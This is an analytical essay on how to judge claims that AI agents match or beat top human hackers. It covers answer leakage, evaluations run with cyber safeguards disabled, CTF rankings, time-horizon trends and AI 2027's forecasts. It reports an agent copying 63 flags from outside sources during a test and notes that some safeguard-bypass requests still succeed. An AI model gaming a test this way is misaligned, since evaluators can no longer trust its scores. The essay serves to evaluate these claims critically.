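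Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, tried to measure how much leaked answers raise AI agents' scores. Agents using models from 2024 and 2025 solved 14.4% of the problems in an old, published collection but only 6.3% in live contests, whose problems were new. Some of that gap could be because the live problems were harder. More direct evidence came when the researchers gave one agent web search. Its score on the old problems rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and its logs contained 63 cases of copying a flag from an outside source. Searching alone isn't cheating, since human contestants look up techniques all the time, but copying the answer is.

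Newer models still do much better on older problems. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Here too, the gap may exist because the newer problems are harder.

The remedy is to use fresh tasks, written for the trial or kept private. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published 100 of their tasks and kept the other 150 private so that later models can't learn the answers to those 150 from the published set. People need fresh tasks too, because an expert may have entered the contest where an old task appeared or read about the flaw it involves.

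### Ability and public access

For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and warned that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in the public versions. This is the right way to test whether AI is superhuman, because a low score with safeguards on may mean only that the model refused.

Two of the agents that Lin and colleagues tried, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the job and found nothing, although ARTEMIS didn't refuse when it used the same underlying models. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count refusals as failures, which makes sense for measuring how useful a product is but can understate the model's ability.

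OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most people would therefore get much less help with an attack than a score measured with safeguards off suggests. But 8.5% of the requests in those tests still got through, and safeguards offer little protection if someone steals the model.

### People who already work with AI

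Tang and colleagues studied a 24-hour contest in which university students worked on 17 new problems. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study, which gave them access to an AI assistant. The best autonomous agent scored 4,900 out of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams.

The agent almost beat the human teams, but many of the people on them were working with AI, including models from the same family as the agent's. This help may have made the teams stronger, in which case the agent's result is more impressive than it looks. It may also have held some of them back, since participants complained of losing time to flawed reasoning and code that didn't work. The scores don't show how the teams would have done without AI. The agent's developers later gave it light guidance on the five problems it had missed, and it solved two of them. This raised its score to 5,700, enough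 for first place, but with human help.

A better trial would compare three groups: AI alone, people with their ordinary tools, and people with AI. It could test both whether AI is superhuman and whether people still add anything to what AI does alone.

Testers may soon find it hard to recruit people who are used to working without AI. Professionals who have delegated much of their work to agents for a year or two could be out of practice without them, which would make the AI look better by comparison. Testers could instead use human scores from before AI tools became common, but those scores are for old tasks, whose answers may have leaked.

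### Who publishes the result

Alias Robotics developed CAI, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at the company published its contest results. Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS, ran the trial in which it came second and designed the scoring. Whoever runs a trial makes dozens of small decisions about tasks, people, time limits and scoring, and someone who hopes for a particular result can bias many of them without noticing. The developers' involvement doesn't mean these results are wrong.

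Selective publication can mislead even if every trial is fair. Suppose a company enters its agent in five contests, and the agent has an even chance of beating the human field in each. By the same formula as for repeated tries, the company has a 97% chance of at least one win to announce. If it doesn't report the losses, readers will think the agent is much better than it is.

McCaslin and colleagues argue for demanding openness from AI companies by citing worse cases in other industries, including Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests and Merck's concealment of worrying data about the painkiller Vioxx. They also mention that bias can make a model look less dangerous, as when a company reports only results with safeguards on. So it helps to ask what the publisher gains. This is hard to tell for OpenAI's "Critical" rating of Astra, because the rating invites restrictions on the model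 and also advertises how capable it is.

Using outside testers reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate Astra, and in its report thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing. Such a tester gets access that complete outsiders don't have, and may want to keep that access. A result deserves more weight when the tester fixed the rules in advance, reported the failures and published enough for others to check. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, for example, released the records of 4,400 attempts along with their public tasks.

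If a company says that its agent broke into a program, the program's maintainers can often confirm it. A claim that experts couldn't do the same is harder to check, because readers have to trust that the company chose good experts and gave them a fair chance.

### A checklist and an invented trial

Imagine that a company announces that its agent solved 17 of 20 exploit-writing tasks, while professionals solved 9 on average. Here is what a reader should ask, with invented answers:

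| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who were the people, and how did the best one do? | Eight professionals with at least five years' experience. The best solved 14 tasks. |
| What time, money and tools did each side have? | People had two hours per task at $100 an hour. The agent cost $10 per try. Both had the usual tools and the web, and the people had no AI. |
| How many tries did each side have, and what did a failure cost? | The agent had five tries per task and each person had one session. Everyone worked on private copies, so failures did no harm. |
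| Could either side have seen the answers? | Six tasks came from old contests with published solutions. The agent solved all six and the best person solved three. |
| Were the safeguards on? | No. |
| Who ran the trial, and can others check it? | The company chose the tasks and published no transcripts. |

The comparison should exclude the six old tasks, because nobody can tell whether the agent solved them or looked up the answers. On the other 14, the agent solved 17 − 6 = 11 and the best person solved 14 − 3 = 11, so they tie, whereas the headline result had the agent ahead 17 to 9.

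Allowing the agent five tries is acceptable here because failed tries had little consequence and a working exploit is easy to recognise. For a job where the first failure could alert a defender, the fair comparison would use the agent's average on a single try. If that average were 7 of the 14, the agent would be well behind the best person.

The agent did cost less. Five tries at each of the 14 tasks cost $700, or about $64 per success. The best person's 28 hours cost $2,800, or about $255 per success. If the company's account is accurate, its agent, running with safeguards off, matched the best of eight professionals at a quarter of the price. To claim that the agent is better than the best people, the company would need stronger opponents, more new tasks and an outside tester.

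## Judging results from hacking competitions

In a hacking contest, AI and people can work on the same new problems at the same time, and a computer checks their answers, so contests are an obvious source of human baselines. AI agents have entered many of them since 2025, finishing anywhere from first place to below 850th. Conclusions about how AI compares with people therefore depend heavily on which contests one counts and how one interprets a rank.

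### Two formats and what they reward

Most contests use a format called Jeopardy. The organisers publish separate problems in categories such as cryptography and web security, and each flag earns points. In the student contest that Tang and colleagues ran, an easy problem was worth 300 points, a medium one 500 and a hard one 1,000. Speed usually breaks ties, and some contests also award points for it. AI Village's *HalCTF*, a contest for autonomous agents at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, gave the most points for a problem to whoever solved it first.

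The other main format is attack-and-defence. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026) explains that each team runs a copy of the same flawed service on its own server. Teams break into one another's servers to steal flags while repairing their own. The game runs in short rounds, and the score for each round depends on how many flags a team stole and whether its own service still works, so a team that switches its service off to protect itself lowers its score.

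DEF CON's main contest uses both formats. According to CTFtime, a site that lists and ranks contests, the May 2026 online qualifier used the Jeopardy format. In the finals, teams attack each other. Georgia Tech says a new rule in the 2026 finals let a team win back some of the points for a stolen flag by finding that flag in recordings of network traffic.

Jeopardy contests reward solving many self-contained problems quickly. Attack-and-defence contests also reward repairing software and reacting to opponents. Nearly all published ranks for AI come from Jeopardy contests.

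### AI agents' ranks in 2025

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, and Hack The Box, which sells security training, ran a contest called "AI vs Humans" in March 2025. It had 20 problems, mostly in cryptography and reverse engineering. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that 403 teams registered and 158 solved at least one problem. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 problems. The best of them, CAI from Alias Robotics, came 20th.

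The same agents did much worse in Cyber Apocalypse, a larger Hack The Box contest with more varied problems. CAI solved 20 of the 62 problems and came 859th, and the other agents solved between two and five. CAI's operators ran it for only three of the 72 hours, so it could probably have placed higher with more time. The Decoder covered both contests in *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, a headline that is true of most teams but not the best ones.

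Palisade later tried GPT-5 in three live contests. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how people pasted each problem into ChatGPT or gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and showed the model the error message when a solution failed. The model's best result was 25th place in the qualifier for ASIS CTF, one of the hardest contests of the year, ahead of 93% of the 368 teams that solved at least one problem. It came 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518 in the other two. It solved ten problems across the three contests.

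GPT-5 came 25th at ASIS, between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. Both teams usually place much higher, and they may have sent only some of their members or stopped early. GPT-5's overall place is therefore better evidence of its level than its closeness to two world-class teams.

### The season of one company's agent

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report CAI's results in five contests. Their company sells access to the agent, and they call the season a series of "dominations", a description that fits the agent's best moments better than its final ranks:

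| Contest | Teams | Best rank during play | Final rank | How long CAI ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 163 | 6 | 21 | 3 hours |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22 | 859 | 3 of 72 hours |
| Dragos (industrial systems) | Over 1,200 | 1 | 6 | 24 of 48 hours |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14 | 21 | 24 hours, starting on day 51 of 64 |
| Neurogrid | 155, all using AI | 1 | 1 | About two days |

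The company's claim that CAI outperformed 99% of teams on average uses CAI's best rank during play. A fast starter ranks highest early in a long contest, before slower teams have submitted much. The company attributes CAI's lower final ranks to planned pauses. That's reasonable for Cyber Apocalypse, but in the Dragos contest CAI scored its last points about 20 hours in, nearly four hours before its operators stopped it.

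CAI won the $50,000 prize at Neurogrid, a Hack The Box contest in November 2025, with 41 of 45 flags. Only AI teams competed for that prize. In the results section, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI reached about 10,500 points in 64 minutes and that a rival AI team needed more than 24 hours. In the discussion, they attribute those 24 hours to human teams and conclude that CAI was 20 times faster than people, which their results don't support.

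Hack The Box gave human-only teams the same problems at the same time, and one of those teams solved all 36. CAI won the AI division by solving 32. Some problems had more than one flag, which would explain why CAI's total is out of 45.

### People with AI against people without it

Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares the Neurogrid results of 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one problem. People supervised the AI teams' agents, so the comparison tests people working with AI rather than AI alone.

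In the report's most prominent comparison, 73% of teams on the AI side and 46% of human-only teams solved at least one problem. These figures are easy to misread as the share of problems solved. Among teams that solved at least one, the AI side solved 27% of the problems and the human-only side 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Across all active teams, Hack The Box puts the ratio at 3.2, partly because more than half of the human-only teams solved nothing.

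The size of the AI lead also depends on how the results are averaged. Hack The Box divides the AI side's solve rate by the human side's for each problem, then averages the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to problems that hardly anyone solved. Suppose AI teams solve one problem 40% of the time and another 4% of the time, while human teams manage 20% and 0.5%. The ratios are 2 and 8, so the average lead is 5 times. But the AI side's average solve rate is 22% and the human side's is 10.25%, a lead of only 2.1 times.

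The AI teams' lead in problems solved was 2.4 times on very easy problems, 3.9 on medium ones and 3.0 on hard ones. It shrank from medium to hard problems, but it shrank more clearly with the skill of the teams. Among the top 5% of each side, the lead was 1.7 times, though the AI teams were about four times faster. Accounts of speed across all teams differ. Hack The Box calculates from median times that AI teams were 43% faster, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average.

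The human team's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were eight times as many human-only teams as AI teams (958 to 120). If the two groups had been equally good, the best team would still have been human-only about 89% of the time. But all 120 AI teams failed to solve the same three problems. In November 2025, at least, people with AI had not overtaken the best people without it.

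### Results in 2026

Tang and colleagues published the results of their student contest in February 2026. The best of the 12 combinations of scaffold and model they tested would have placed second among the top ten human teams. It solved 12 of 17 problems and used about $96 of AI services, with up to three tries at each problem and a larger budget each time. With the weakest of the three models, the same scaffold scored 1,100 points instead of 4,900.

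The opponents were good students, not the world's best hackers. Of the 41 contestants who joined the study, 34 were undergraduates, 17 had never played in such a contest and three rated as experts. In *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*, Claw Stack reports a similar result for its own agents, which ran unattended at BearcatCTF 2026, solved 40 of 44 problems and came 20th of 362 teams.

A system built by the security company Veria Labs solved all 52 problems at BSidesSF CTF and took first place among 688 teams, but 15 other teams also solved them all.

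In July an "AI hacker" reached the finals of Codegate, a major international contest in Seoul, for the first time. It came 18th in the general division (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). Commentators took this to mean that AI still trailed human strategy on complex problems, but 유 also writes that skill in combining several AI models decided who won, which means the AI hacker lost to people who were using AI themselves.

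Scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 problems from four professional-level contests, have risen even faster. When it launched, AI agents could solve only the problems that people had solved fairly quickly, while the hardest problem had taken a human team almost 25 hours. Shapira reports that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 now solves 92.9% of the problems in a single try and 97% when allowed ten tries. The benchmark is close to saturated. The UK AI Security Institute's shorter cyber tasks are too, at least when models work without a token limit.

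However, solutions to these problems have been online for years. Other old contest problems have proved harder. In an April 2026 test on 200 problems from student contests, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 59%. Tools made a large difference in that test. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 42.5% to 52% when the testers gave it an operating system with more security software installed.

### AI in attack-and-defence

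Machines competed in attack-and-defence hacking contests long before language models could. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA had seven automated systems attack one another and repair their own software for nearly ten hours without human help. The contest showed that a machine could handle both attack and defence in a simplified environment, but it didn't compare the machines with people.

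A better comparison comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in April 2026, where teams only defend. Professional hackers attacked ten eight-member student teams, each the winner of a regional round, and an eleventh team made up entirely of AI, which came seventh. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied up to 32 agents for the AI team and that its employees gave them little help.

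The AI team finished ahead of four regional champions, which is impressive, but behind six teams of students. The ranking doesn't show which side had the harder time, because the teams faced different opponents. Two of the professionals concentrated on the AI team and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, plan and carry out many of their attacks, sometimes while they were out getting lunch. The other professionals attacked the students. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (Qweary, 2026) describes a regional round in March where two Anthropic research fellows entered a similar team of 30 to 40 agents.

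At the DEF CON finals in August 2026, the team Blue Water won with 578,103 points, 27% more than the runner-up. Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the team, doesn't mention AI in its account, so it is unclear how much the finalists used it. AI did help people win a smaller problem-solving contest at the same conference. According to ThreatCluster's *AUTOCRYPT Secures First Place at DEF CON 34 Automotive Hacking Competition* (2026), a team of human specialists working with several AI agents beat 83 teams at hacking cars and finished every problem in half the time allowed.

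### From rank to skill

A percentile depends on which teams count as competitors. GPT-5 finished ahead of 93% of the active teams in the ASIS qualifier but 97% of those that registered. In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI was in the top 11% of registered teams and the top 22% of those that solved anything. Counting only active teams is better, but that still includes beginners who solved one easy problem and left. Knowing who finished ahead of the AI is more useful for judging whether it beats the best people.

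First place can also depend on speed alone. At BSidesSF, 16 teams had full marks, so a tie-break on speed decided their order. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) points out that a team can win such a tie by paying for more agents and faster computers. Speed is valuable in security, but among teams that have solved every problem, it doesn't measure who could have solved a harder one.

Human solving times can overstate how long people worked on a problem. GPT-5 took 35 minutes to solve a cryptography problem that only 32 teams at ASIS solved. The human median was almost six hours, though the fastest team took 25 minutes. Reworr and colleagues measured human times from when the organisers published the problem, so the six hours include time that teams spent on other problems or asleep.

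AI teams also make many attempts in parallel. Veria Labs' system runs several models on every problem at once, and another model passes useful discoveries between them. A small, quick model solves the easy problems while a slower one works on the hard ones. A scoreboard lists all this as a single team, so the team's rank reflects the whole operation and its budget, not one model's skill. This isn't necessarily unfair, since human teams also divide the work, and Blue Water combined players from six existing teams.

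Competition problems differ from real work most in that somebody built each one to have an answer. That person puts in a flaw, supplies the relevant files and usually gives a hint. Contestants know that a solution exists, and capturing the flag confirms that they've found it. Someone examining a real program may spend weeks on code that has no serious flaw, and has to decide alone when to give up, which is a judgement that contests can't test.

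### Whether contests still measure skill

A good reply to these doubts is that people have used the same contests for years to find talented hackers. Carnegie Mellon University describes the DEF CON contest, which its students have won, as a place where leading security engineers measure their skills against one another. If a high rank is good evidence of a person's skill, it seems unfair to dismiss it when an AI system earns one.

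The reply is right about the skill that the contests test directly. An agent that breaks a new cipher in half an hour can break ciphers. But employers infer much more than that from a person's rank. Someone who became good at contests has usually learned a lot else too, such as how to investigate an unfamiliar system or tell when a result is wrong. Rank is a sign of those other abilities because they tend to accompany contest skill in people, but they may not in AI.

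There is some evidence that a test designed for people can mislead when an AI system takes it. On AICrypto, a cryptography benchmark that Shapira describes, the best model scored 97.8% on multiple-choice questions, ahead of the best human expert's 94.1%. On practical problems that required an actual attack, the best model solved about 55%, while the experts averaged 81%. A person who knew the theory that well would probably have solved many more of the practical problems. The models have improved since then.

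Alias Robotics itself accepts a version of this argument. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare a specialist who has practised contests for 10,000 hours with a researcher who spent 100 hours on them and then moved on to other security work. The specialist would win the contest, but the researcher might be more useful to an employer. They warn that winning contests is not "cybersecurity superintelligence". A few months later, the company applied that term to its own technology with much less caution.

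They also call Jeopardy a "solved game" for good agents, which is much closer to the truth for ordinary contests than for the hardest ones. In April 2026 Include Security wrote that AI working alone still couldn't solve most of the problems at DEF CON or at hxp, another elite contest. But Debono, whose company OtterSec has set aside $100,000 to find better formats, writes that since GPT-5.5 a model can often solve medium-hard problems at the first attempt. A Jeopardy ranking then depends more on a team's token budget than on its skill.

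Hacking competitions may also be getting worse at identifying talented people, because a strong result from a "human" team may now be weak evidence of what its members can do unaided. In Hack The Box's 2026 skills benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). Fifteen teams solved everything, up from three in 2025, though the organisers had also changed the problems.

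Some organisers have responded by separating human play from AI play. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans generative AI because the best way to win had become improving one's agents instead of learning. UMassCTF (2026) added an "Old Fashioned" division for people who prefer the traditional contest, which uses the same challenges as the regular division. Such divisions would also provide a baseline for unaided human performance, if players keep to the rules.

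Debono doubts that attack-and-defence contests are enough, because they favour large teams and because preparation or scoring tricks can matter more than finding flaws. He prefers problems with no maximum score. In one he wrote, teams had to work out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then write programs that played against each other. Uncapped scores could measure how far the best AI is ahead of or behind the best people, which a contest with 16 perfect scores can't.

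### The six tests

These results fall short of "superhuman" if the standard is the best human teams. Agents working alone have beaten most human teams, including strong ones, but none of these results puts an unaided agent clearly ahead of the best teams at an elite contest. However, most of the rankings belong to models from 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, so while they are good evidence of what AI could do then, they are weak evidence of its current limits.

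The gap in skill between AI and human teams is hard to measure, because scores have a maximum and good teams are reaching it. If an AI team and a human team both get full marks, they may be equally skilled, or either one may be far better and the problems were too easy to show it.

Results differ between contests on which categories AI is good at. Tang and colleagues found cryptography the easiest category for agents, but in Alias Robotics' comparison it was one of the two in which people were faster than CAI. Forensics was CAI's best category in that comparison, but the one where AI helped least at Neurogrid. Problems within a category probably vary too much for a handful of them to represent it. Shapira describes a 2026 study that shows a more specific weakness. The best agents solved 19 of 30 new web problems, but they often failed when finding the flaw required understanding what the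 application was meant to do. The planning model identified the right flaw in 23 cases, and only four of those attacks failed, so finding the flaw was harder than exploiting it.

Reliability matters less in hacking competitions than almost anywhere else in security, because a wrong flag usually carries little penalty and a failed attack raises no alarm. Meta's 92.9% success rate on single tries shows high reliability, but only on old problems.

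Cost is AI's clearest advantage. The agent in the student contest cost about $8 per problem solved. Its total cost equals about two hours of a security professional's pay at $49 an hour, the rate Alias Robotics assumed in its own comparison. These figures leave out the 11 other combinations the researchers tried and the work of building the agent.

Jeopardy contests can't test robustness, because contestants face no opponent who responds to them. In the national defence contest, attackers fought back with malware they had written for the event, and six student teams finished ahead of the agents.

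## Measuring ability by the length of human work, and forecasting from it

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed measuring a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. Unlike a contest score, this measure has no fixed maximum. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Other researchers have since applied the method to hacking, and many of the claims that AI's hacking ability doubles every few months are based on their results.

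### From timed experts to a time horizon

The method has four steps. First, testers time people with relevant expertise on each task. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours. The length is therefore how long the task takes someone who can do it.

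Next, the testers run the model on every task and record how often it succeeds. Success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer, so the third step is to fit a logistic curve, which slopes down from nearly 100% to nearly 0%:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−b(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task of length t, and b is how steeply that chance falls each time the length doubles. The model's 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the exponent is zero and p is ½. The last step is to calculate the task length for the required reliability, which for 80% is h/2^(1.39/b).

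Suppose h is 120 minutes and b is 0.6. The 80% horizon is then 24 minutes, and the model would complete eight-hour tasks about 23% of the time. Its makers could truthfully advertise a horizon of two hours or of 24 minutes, so a horizon means little without its success rate. Horizons measure how long tasks take people, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against mistaking them for the time an agent can work unattended. A model with a two-hour horizon might take five minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

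The curve rests on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, while outside that range the assumption held fairly well. So a model needed much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are mostly general software tasks, but if security tasks followed a similar pattern, early progress on them would look faster than it was.

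Human time can also be a poor guide to how hard an individual task is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI struggles with some simple spatial puzzles but quickly does other work that would take people an extremely long time. The method works only if such differences roughly average out.

### Horizons for hacking

Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, made an early attempt to apply the method to hacking, using five benchmarks with tasks that take people between half a second and 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every five months. Around the same time, METR estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes on software tasks.

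Part of this gap may come from the human times. For problems from Cybench, the benchmark of professional-level contest problems, the human time is that of the fastest team in the contest, and Peters used these times as the main guide for estimating the others. A typical expert would take longer, so using typical experts' times would lengthen both the tasks and the models' horizons. In a discussion of the study, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason for the low result. Peters's follow-up note, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), lists other weaknesses: each model had one try per task, Peters relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times, and all the longer tasks came from contests.

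Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a larger study in 2026 that addressed several of these problems. It covered 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) lists the study's seven benchmarks, which include simple command-line exercises and real flaws in published software as well as contest problems.

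Lyptus found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months counting only models released since 2024. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 30 seconds. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 3.2 hours.

Those two models had a budget of two million tokens. When Lyptus raised it to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon grew from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Letting the same model work longer therefore added about 1.8 doublings, or as much as ten months of progress at the recent rate. AISI also found that results on its simulated networks kept improving as it raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million. So a horizon depends on both the budget and the success rate, and a study with a fixed budget can miss progress if newer models make better use of extra tokens.

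### The trend that broke

AISI measures horizons on its own self-contained tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the horizon was doubling roughly every eight months. The report described this as an upper bound on the doubling time, so growth could have been faster. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above both trends.

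The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend much on any one model. Leaving out a single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software. The human times are less certain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human times for them.

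The new models are far ahead of the trend. With at most 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's longest task takes a person 12 hours, which is 45 times as long, or about 5.5 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, a model on the trend would have reached 12 hours about 26 months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or in late 2027. But Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of the longest tasks every time under the same token limit.

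Dividing six months by 5.5 gives a doubling time of about five weeks, but that may be too short, because Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range line and the best models of September 2025 may have started from a longer horizon. Six tasks are also very few. If they were a random sample of long security tasks, a model able to solve only 61% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance (0.61^6) of being able to solve all six. Mythos Preview's true 80% horizon could therefore be shorter than 12 hours or several times longer. The curve can't show which, because the model failed none of the six tasks and so gave no evidence of where its failures begin.

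AISI left open whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The research group Epoch AI addressed this question by combining about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, without using human completion times. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The worked example would put Mythos Preview about 20 months ahead. Epoch AI's estimate is more believable because it draws on many more tasks and some of the benchmarks still had room for higher scores, though most of them measure exploit writing.

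AISI has since built harder simulated networks. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026), AISI expected the hardest one to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". But AISI reported on 1 December 2026 that two models had already solved it.

### Why a long horizon isn't superhuman

In a horizon study, a task's length is the time a person took to finish it, or an expert's estimate of that time. A task that nobody can do has no length, so the study can't include it. Even a perfect result would therefore show only that a model can do long tasks that people can also do.

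The horizon also doesn't compare the model's success rate with people's. Suppose ten experts try two tasks that are each six hours long, and all ten finish the first but only one finishes the second. A model that completes each task half the time is well behind the experts on the first and well ahead of them on the second, yet both tasks count the same toward its horizon.

A task can also take a long time because it is tedious. Adding up 50,000 numbers by hand would take a person days, so a spreadsheet has a very long horizon for addition, but that doesn't make it good at mathematics. In security, checking hundreds of machines for the same known weakness may take longer than thinking of the one idea that breaks a well-protected program.

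A model's horizon also depends on whose work is timed. If testers timed the world's best hackers instead of ordinary professionals, the same tasks would have shorter lengths and the same model would have a shorter horizon. Testers also score the model's work only as a success or a failure, so an exploit that barely works counts as much as one that works cleanly.

Testers could use a horizon study to compare AI with the best people by recording how often those people complete each task within a fixed time and what their work costs. Without those records, a long horizon is good evidence that AI can do more than small pieces of a hacker's job, but it doesn't show that AI does the job better than the best people.

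### Extending the line

To forecast from a doubling time, one assumes that it stays the same. If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, then after m months it will be

h₀ × 2^(m/d)

For AI to complete hacking tasks that take a month of human work, or about 167 hours, the length of task it can complete would have to double 5.7 times from Opus 4.6's 3.2 hours in February 2026. That would happen in late 2028 at Lyptus' doubling rate since 2024, or in late 2030 at its rate since 2019. Both rates come from the same study and differ only in which models they include.

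The newest models are often missing from such a trend because testers can't measure them well. *The Customer Is the Builder* projects METR's horizons forward but, following METR's rule, leaves out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. This keeps unreliable measurements out of the trend but makes a recent acceleration harder to detect. The paper's uncertainty ranges don't account for the choice of tasks, and it presents its dates as conditional on the trend continuing.

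### AI 2027's predictions

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop through 2027. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which leads the field, and an invented Chinese rival, DeepCent. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, uses two measures of hacking ability:

- The **hacking horizon** is the time T for which an AI can solve 50% of the hacking tasks that would take a top professional team of five people time T. The AI must not need more time or money than the team.
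- **Top-hacker-equivalents** are the size of the team of top professionals that an AI could replace. It must complete 95% of the tasks that would take that team a given time, and do them more cheaply or faster.

Both come much closer to a test of superhuman ability than METR's horizon does, because they specify top professionals and take account of cost. Dean made these estimates and predictions for OpenBrain's best internal model:

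| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon | Top-hacker-equivalents, 8-hour tasks | Top-hacker-equivalents, 200-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 1 | Under 1 |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 3 | Under 1 |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | 15 | Under 1 |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 250 | 10 |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours | 100,000 | 6,000 |

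Up to the end of 2026, Dean bases the horizon on Cybench. The hardest Cybench problem took the fastest team about 25 hours. Dean assumes that on a real target, a team would typically have to try about five approaches before one worked, so full marks on Cybench correspond to a horizon of 25/5 = 5 hours.

For 2027, Dean ties the horizon to how much AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, a factor that reaches 1,000 by December. The predicted horizon doubles about every five months until the end of 2026 and then about every 24 days. So the enormous horizons for late 2027 depend on a prediction about AI research and don't follow from any measured trend in hacking.

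The top-hacker-equivalents are even less reliable. Dean multiplies the horizon by five people and divides by the length of the task, so a horizon of 400 hours becomes 400 × 5/8 = 250 people for a working day. This equates five people working for ten weeks with 250 people working for one day. Dean says he is unsure how to model team size and assumes that the advantages and disadvantages of larger teams cancel out. The calculation also starts from tasks that the AI solves 50% of the time, although the definition requires 95%. On the example curve with b = 0.6, the 95% horizon is about a thirtieth of the 50% horizon, so the equivalents could be far too high.

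The Cybench predictions have held up well. Dean predicted that in December 2025 a model costing no more than people would solve 80% of the problems, with up to ten tries at each. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved about 82% of a subset of the problems in a single try, as Peters noted at the time. By June 2026 Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the benchmark, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has since scored 97% with ten tries. It isn't clear that these results met Dean's cost condition.

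The hacking horizon is harder to check, because nobody has timed top teams of five on a suitable set of tasks. We can check the predictions roughly by converting them into hours of one person's work. Fifty minutes for five people is about 4 hours of work, and Lyptus measured 3 to 10.5 hours shortly after December 2025, depending on the token budget. The prediction for December 2026 is 25 hours of work. AISI's tasks stop at 12 hours, which Mythos Preview managed in the spring, so the prediction could easily have been too low. But Lyptus and AISI compared AI with professionals in general and used many tasks with known solutions, and both choices make the horizon longer than it would be under Dean's definition.

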